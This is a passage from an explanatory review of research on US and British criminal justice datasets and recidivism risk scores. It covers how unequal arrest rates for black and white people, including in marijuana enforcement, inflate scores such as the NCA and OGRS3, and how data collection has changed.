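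The reply is convincing where misuse comes from honest mistakes. The data were already public, and a researcher who reads that the COMPAS dataset counts only arrests in one county is less likely to treat its outcome column as an accurate measure of crime. But researchers kept using the COMPAS data carelessly even though they had been open to scrutiny since 2016. If Bao and colleagues are right that reviewers' expectations are part of the cause, better documentation will not be enough to stop the misuse.

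The reply is weaker when misuse is deliberate. A company can train a product on NeuLaw without telling anyone, and outsiders cannot criticise a use they do not know about. Any harm would fall partly on defendants, who never agreed to take part and cannot opt out of court records. Still, a company that wanted the data could find them without the survey, so the survey probably added little to this danger.

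The paper's recommendations are all about using, documenting and linking data carefully. The paper advises machine learning researchers to work with criminologists and read their literature. It does not propose a regulator or any restriction on who may use the data.

### The repository and the federal data since 2022

Zilka and colleagues put the datasheets on a public website, invited others to add to it, and planned to make major changes once a year. They also intended to cover many more countries. In March 2026 the site still listed 15 datasets, all American, though someone may have corrected individual datasheets.

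One suitable addition is *WCLD* (Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 1.5 million Wisconsin criminal cases from 1970 to 2020. It includes counts of earlier offences, information on reoffending, and a datasheet. It helps fill a gap that previously only the Virginia data filled, and it has far more cases.

The main federal collections continue, with changes that affect their use. The FBI tried to move every police agency from summary totals to NIBRS in January 2021, but only about 66 per cent were ready, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Support for Law Enforcement Agencies’ Transition* (2025). News From The States reported that by 2026 more than 15,000 agencies, covering nearly 90 per cent of the population, were using it. A researcher comparing 2021 with 2026 could mistake the added agencies for a rise in crime.

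The victim survey has lost questions as well as respondents. Morgan (2025), in *Non-substantive change request for the National Crime Victimization Survey*, explained that the Bureau of Justice Statistics removed the survey's questions on gender identity in March 2025 to comply with an executive order. According to the League of Women Voters (2025), by September the bureau had reversed a decision to drop a question about hate crimes against transgender people but had not restored the other questions. Researchers can therefore no longer use the survey to compare how often transgender people and other people are victims of crime.

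Falling participation affects every estimate from the survey. Solomon and Pearl (2025), in *Federal Data in the Crosshairs*, report a response rate of about 54 per cent in 2023, down from 88 per cent in 2013 and below the Census Bureau's 60 per cent threshold for possible quality problems. Statisticians adjust for this, but they cannot be sure that people who decline have had similar experiences of crime to those who answer. Solomon and Pearl also report that the Justice Department deleted national figures on racial disparities in juvenile justice in early 2025. Those figures followed cases from referral to outcome, which few of the fifteen datasets do, though they were not among the fifteen themselves.

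Layoffs in 2025 eliminated the drug survey's federal team, and contractors continued the work. SAMHSA (2026), the health agency that runs the survey, released the 2025 results in July 2026, earlier in the year than ever before. However, the 2024 survey omitted information on drug use by race and ethnicity, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *Federal public health data access reduced*. If the files for researchers omit it too, nobody can use that year's data to repeat Butcher and colleagues' study of racial disparities in marijuana enforcement.

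## How unequal arrest rates distort risk scores

In the UK case study, Zilka and colleagues warned that a tool used early in the criminal justice process, such as one that directs patrols, can make later risk scores less reliable. The two statistical papers measure parts of this problem with American data.

### How a patrol forecast reaches the courtroom

Suppose two estates each have 1,000 drug offences a year. The police send six patrols to the first and four to the second, perhaps because of an old complaint, and each patrol finds ten offences. The records then show 60 offences on the first estate and 40 on the second. If a forecasting program divides next year's patrols in proportion to the records, the split stays at six to four, and new data will never correct it. If the program concentrates on the estate with more recorded offences and sends eight patrols there, the records will show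 four times as many offences on the first estate as on the second, 80 compared with 20.

Residents of the first estate who later come to court will on average have longer records, and so higher scores. If the court releases them, they return to a heavily patrolled estate, where they are more likely to be arrested again. Developers who test the score on new arrests will count each rearrest as a correct prediction.

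Forecasts of crimes other than drug offences can also start this process. Butcher and colleagues report that PredPol's developer advised against using it to predict drug offences, though there is evidence that some police departments did so. Even when departments follow this advice, officers the program sends to look for burglars can find drugs.

### Marijuana enforcement in 2,083 counties

In the marijuana study, Butcher and colleagues define the enforcement rate as the number of incidents police record divided by the estimated number of offences. The enforcement ratio is the rate for black people divided by the rate for white people. A ratio of 2 means that police are twice as likely to record an offence by a black person as one by a white person.

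The incidents came from NIBRS, the FBI's incident-level data, for 2017 to 2019. The researchers kept only those whose sole offence was possessing, using or buying marijuana. To estimate offences, they took the number of days on which respondents to the national drug survey reported using marijuana, and applied these answers to each county's population by race, sex, age and poverty.

The ratio exceeded 2 in 1,494 of 2,083 counties, exceeded 5 in 734, and was below 0.8 in only 38. Many counties had few incidents, so their ratios are uncertain, but in 1,118 counties even the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval was above 2.

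The authors then replaced days of use with days of buying marijuana in public. The number of counties with a ratio above 2 fell to 574, and the number below 0.8 rose to 372. In an invented county, for example, black residents use marijuana on 100,000 days a year in total and white residents on 400,000. The police record 20 incidents for black residents and 40 for white residents, so the ratio is 2. But if black residents buy in public on 10,000 days and white residents on 20,000, the ratio for public buying is 1.

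In the survey, among male users aged 18 to 25 and above the poverty line, black users bought marijuana on an average of 10 days a month and white users on 7. About 35 per cent of the black users bought in public, compared with 20 per cent of the white users.

The drop suggests that part of the disparity comes from how visible the offences are. It doesn't show how much, because buying in public is only a rough measure of what police can see. Most of the incidents involved possession, which police discover by searching someone, and NIBRS does not record what led to the search. Officers may also have been more willing to search black people whose behaviour was no more visible than anyone else's.

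The cause of unequal arrest rates makes little difference to a risk score. A man who smokes marijuana in the park because his flat is crowded commits no more offences than one who smokes it at home, but he is likely to be arrested more often. Butcher and colleagues conclude that enforcement focuses on activities that are "more *visible* rather than more *illegal*".

The disparity also appears for other offences. The ratio was above 2 in 73 per cent of counties with data on driving under the influence, and in 62 per cent of those with data on drunkenness. Legalising marijuana did not remove the disparity. Recorded incidents fell in all six states that legalised it during the 2010s and had enough data, but the ratio rose in four of them. The ratio also rose in states where marijuana stayed illegal, and the estimates are too imprecise to show that legalisation made it rise faster.

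### Adding the offences that police missed

For the risk score study, Zilka and colleagues took a random sample of 10,000 people from the Harris County records in NeuLaw, covering 1992 to 2012, and calculated four scores for each person. The New Criminal Arrest (NCA) and New Violent Criminal Arrest (NVCA) scores, which run from 1 to 6, come from the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool. The other two were the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) and OGRS3, the third version of the British reconviction scale. None of the four uses race as an input.

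One encounter with the police can change a person's NCA score. The NCA gives two points to anyone aged 22 or younger and one point for an earlier misdemeanour conviction. Suppose two men of 21 have both carried marijuana for years, and the police have just arrested both for theft. One has a conviction for possession, while the other has never been searched. The man with the conviction gets three points, which convert to a score of 3, while the other gets two points, which convert to a score of 2.

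The researchers first matched black and white people of the same sex and age group who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The average gap in scores was small, at most 2.76 per cent of a score's range. But if police make an arrest for a larger share of black people's offences than of white people's, this method compares black people with white people who have committed more crime, which makes the scores look fairer than they are.

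To compare people with similar offending, the authors had to estimate the offences missing from the records. They did this separately for each type of offence and each group, defined by age, sex and race, with two formulas:

N = A / AR

U = λN − A

A is the number of arrests, AR is the arrest rate, and N is the estimated total number of offences. Some of these offences were committed by people who have no arrest record and so do not appear in the Harris County data. λ (lambda) is the share of N that the authors attribute to people who do appear there, and U is the number of unobserved offences they then add to those people's records.

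In an invented example with λ = 1, two groups have 100 arrests each, but the arrest rate is 10 per cent in the first and 5 per cent in the second. The first group has therefore committed 1,000 offences, 900 of them unobserved, and the second has committed 2,000, 1,900 of them unobserved. If λ were 0.5, the numbers to add would be 400 and 900.

The arrest rates for drug offences and driving under the influence came from a national drug survey, and those for property crime, assault, robbery and sex offences came from a national victim survey.

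The authors distributed the extra offences at random within each group, giving people with more arrests for the same type of offence a greater chance of receiving them. The parameter ω (omega) sets how much greater. In a group with nine unobserved offences per person, someone with three arrests is 1.2 times as likely to receive each offence as someone with one arrest if ω is 1, and about twice as likely if ω is 10. The authors then matched people again, using both real arrests and simulated offences.

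### The gap before and after

The table shows how much higher black people's scores were, on average, than those of matched white people, as a percentage of each score's range. The second column of results uses λ = 1 and ω = 1.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on arrests and simulated offences |
|---|---|---|
| NCA | 1.11 | 7.12 |
| NVCA | 0.88 | 4.65 |
| OGRS3 | 0.54 | 4.47 |
| VPRAI | 2.76 | 10.72 |

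On the NCA's scale of 1 to 6, the larger gap averages 0.36 of a point, as if just over a third of the black people scored one level higher than their white matches and the rest scored the same. For OGRS3, the larger gap is about four percentage points in the predicted chance of reoffending.

Zilka and colleagues suggest that the gap is wider for the NCA than for the NVCA because the NCA is more sensitive to drug and drink-driving offences, for which arrest rates differ greatly. The VPRAI result needs more caution because the Texas records lacked three of the tool's nine factors, including employment. The researchers also used past drug convictions to fill in "history of drug abuse", which ties their version of the score closely to drug enforcement.

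### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The authors tried values of λ from 0.3 to 1 and of ω from 1 to 10, and also estimated λ from data. They varied how they grouped offence counts, how they calculated arrest rates, and how long an arrest continued to affect the simulation. The gap between black and white people persisted in every variation, and its size depended more on the choice of score than on λ or ω. Estimating λ from data made the gap slightly smaller.

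The researchers also multiplied the arrest rates for black people by up to five, which roughly doubled the gaps. They did not test smaller differences in arrest rates, reasoning that these would not increase harm. A sceptic would want that test most, because the rates are national averages and enforcement in Harris County may have been more even. It may also have been less even, in which case the true gaps would be larger.

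Adding simulated offences changed the gap between Hispanic and white people only slightly. It went from 0.75 to 0.94 per cent of the range for the NCA, from 0.30 to 0.28 for the NVCA, from 1.19 to 0.89 for OGRS3, and from 0.58 to 0.19 for the VPRAI. (The last two column headings in the published table are swapped, as subtracting the earlier gaps shows.) These results varied considerably with λ and ω. The victim survey had too few Hispanic offenders for reliable arrest rates, so the researchers used white people's rates for all offences except drug offences and driving under the influence. The study is therefore not good evidence that Hispanic people are unaffected.

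The direction of the main result is unsurprising. If black people have fewer unobserved offences for each arrest, they will tend to have more arrests than white people with the same total offending, and so higher scores. The simulation adds an estimate of the size of the effect, which can be only as accurate as the arrest rates it uses.

Those rates have several weaknesses. People may hide their drug use or arrests from an interviewer, and the surveys miss people in prison. Victims have to judge an offender's race and may not know whether the police later arrested anyone. For drugs and driving under the influence, the rate is the share of people admitting to the offence in the past year who also reported an arrest. Someone who smoked marijuana once counts the same as someone who smoked every day, although the marijuana study found that black users buy more often.

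The other parameters are even harder to check. No public data show what ω should be. To estimate λ for violent and property crime, the authors had to use re-arrest in place of reoffending, the same substitution they criticise in risk scores. Setting λ to 1, as in the table, attributes every offence to someone with an arrest record, which cannot be literally true.

The authors calculated the OGRS3 figure by running a British formula on Texas arrests, with American arrest rates, and using arrests that led to no conviction in place of British cautions and warnings, so it is not an estimate for Britain. The result shows that a score built like OGRS3 can have this problem, but its size in England and Wales depends on how arrest rates differ there.

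### What judges do with the scores

A gap in risk scores need not produce an equal gap in sentences. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when judges in Virginia began to receive risk scores at sentencing. The scores influenced the judges' sentences, but the judges often departed from the accompanying recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Zilka and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, add that there was no evidence that racial disparities in sentencing changed.

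In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) reported that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. These effects can offset each other, leaving the average sentence unchanged. Someone whose score is too high because of where the police patrol could therefore spend longer in prison even if the total prison population stays the same.

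### Three recommendations

Zilka and colleagues recommend that designers of risk scores take unequal arrest rates into account. For example, a score could give less weight to arrests for drug possession. The drawback for developers is that if possession arrests help predict new arrests, a score that discounts them will look less accurate in the usual test, even if it has become a better guide to offending.

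They also recommend evaluating scores locally and considering how arrest rates vary between groups and neighbourhoods. This would address the main weakness of their study, but small areas have few cases, which was also a problem for the marijuana study in rural counties.

Finally, they recommend collecting better data. Local estimates of arrest rates would help soon. Studies that follow people for years and record both offences and arrests would eventually show how scores relate to actual risk, but these studies are expensive and depend on people admitting crimes to researchers.

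### British evaluations of OGRS and OASys

The British government has evaluated its own scores by ethnicity, but only against detected offences. In *Revalidation*, Craik, Han and colleagues (2024) examined 81,258 people in England and Wales who began community supervision in the second half of 2018. They compared each score with proven reoffending over the next two years. Overall, OGRS3 overpredicted reoffending by 3.82 percentage points, an error they considered negligible.

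The excess was 2.73 points for black people and 3.90 for white people, according to tables in the Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (2024), so on this measure OGRS3 was not harsher on black people. But it was somewhat worse at telling higher-risk people from lower-risk ones when they were black. When one person reoffended and another did not, or did so later, the first had the higher score about 73 per cent of the time among white people and 71 per cent among black people. According to Computer Weekly, an official evaluation from 2015 also found OASys scores less accurate for people from ethnic minorities.

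These figures cannot answer the question Zilka and colleagues raised. Suppose 60 of every 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, but the authorities detect 50 of them in one group and 40 in the other. A score that predicts 50 per cent for the first group and 40 per cent for the second will appear perfectly accurate, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Craik and colleagues acknowledge that they excluded unreported offences and those that led to no proven outcome.

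Errors in OGRS3 can also affect other scores in OASys, the wider assessment system used in prisons and probation. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* explains that OASys calculators for general and violent reoffending take OGRS3 scores as inputs. A person with an inflated OGRS3 score could therefore get several inflated scores, which a probation officer might mistake for independent warnings.

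A newer version may be coming. Barrow and Matthews's (2026) slides for a probation conference list "OGRS4 generation" among the changes for 2026. In the ministry's tests on the 2018 group, OGRS4's general score ranked people almost exactly as well as OGRS3, with the same difference between black and white people. Its violence score overpredicted reoffending by 6.72 points for black people and 5.03 for white people.

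The government is also looking for new inputs. *Risk of serious violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (2025) describes tests of new algorithms and of extra data from prisons, probation and the police. More police data could improve predictions of proven violence but could also make the scores depend more on where officers patrol.

Hamilton and Ugwudike (2023), in *Behind the numbers*, complained that scientists outside government could not get the data behind OASys, and that no available dataset linked its predictions to the decisions they informed. By August 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Data First* (2025), a programme that gives researchers access to linked justice records, included an OASys dataset. Researchers may now be able to study how scores relate to sentences in England and Wales, but they would still need British arrest rates by ethnicity to estimate the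 offences missing from the records.
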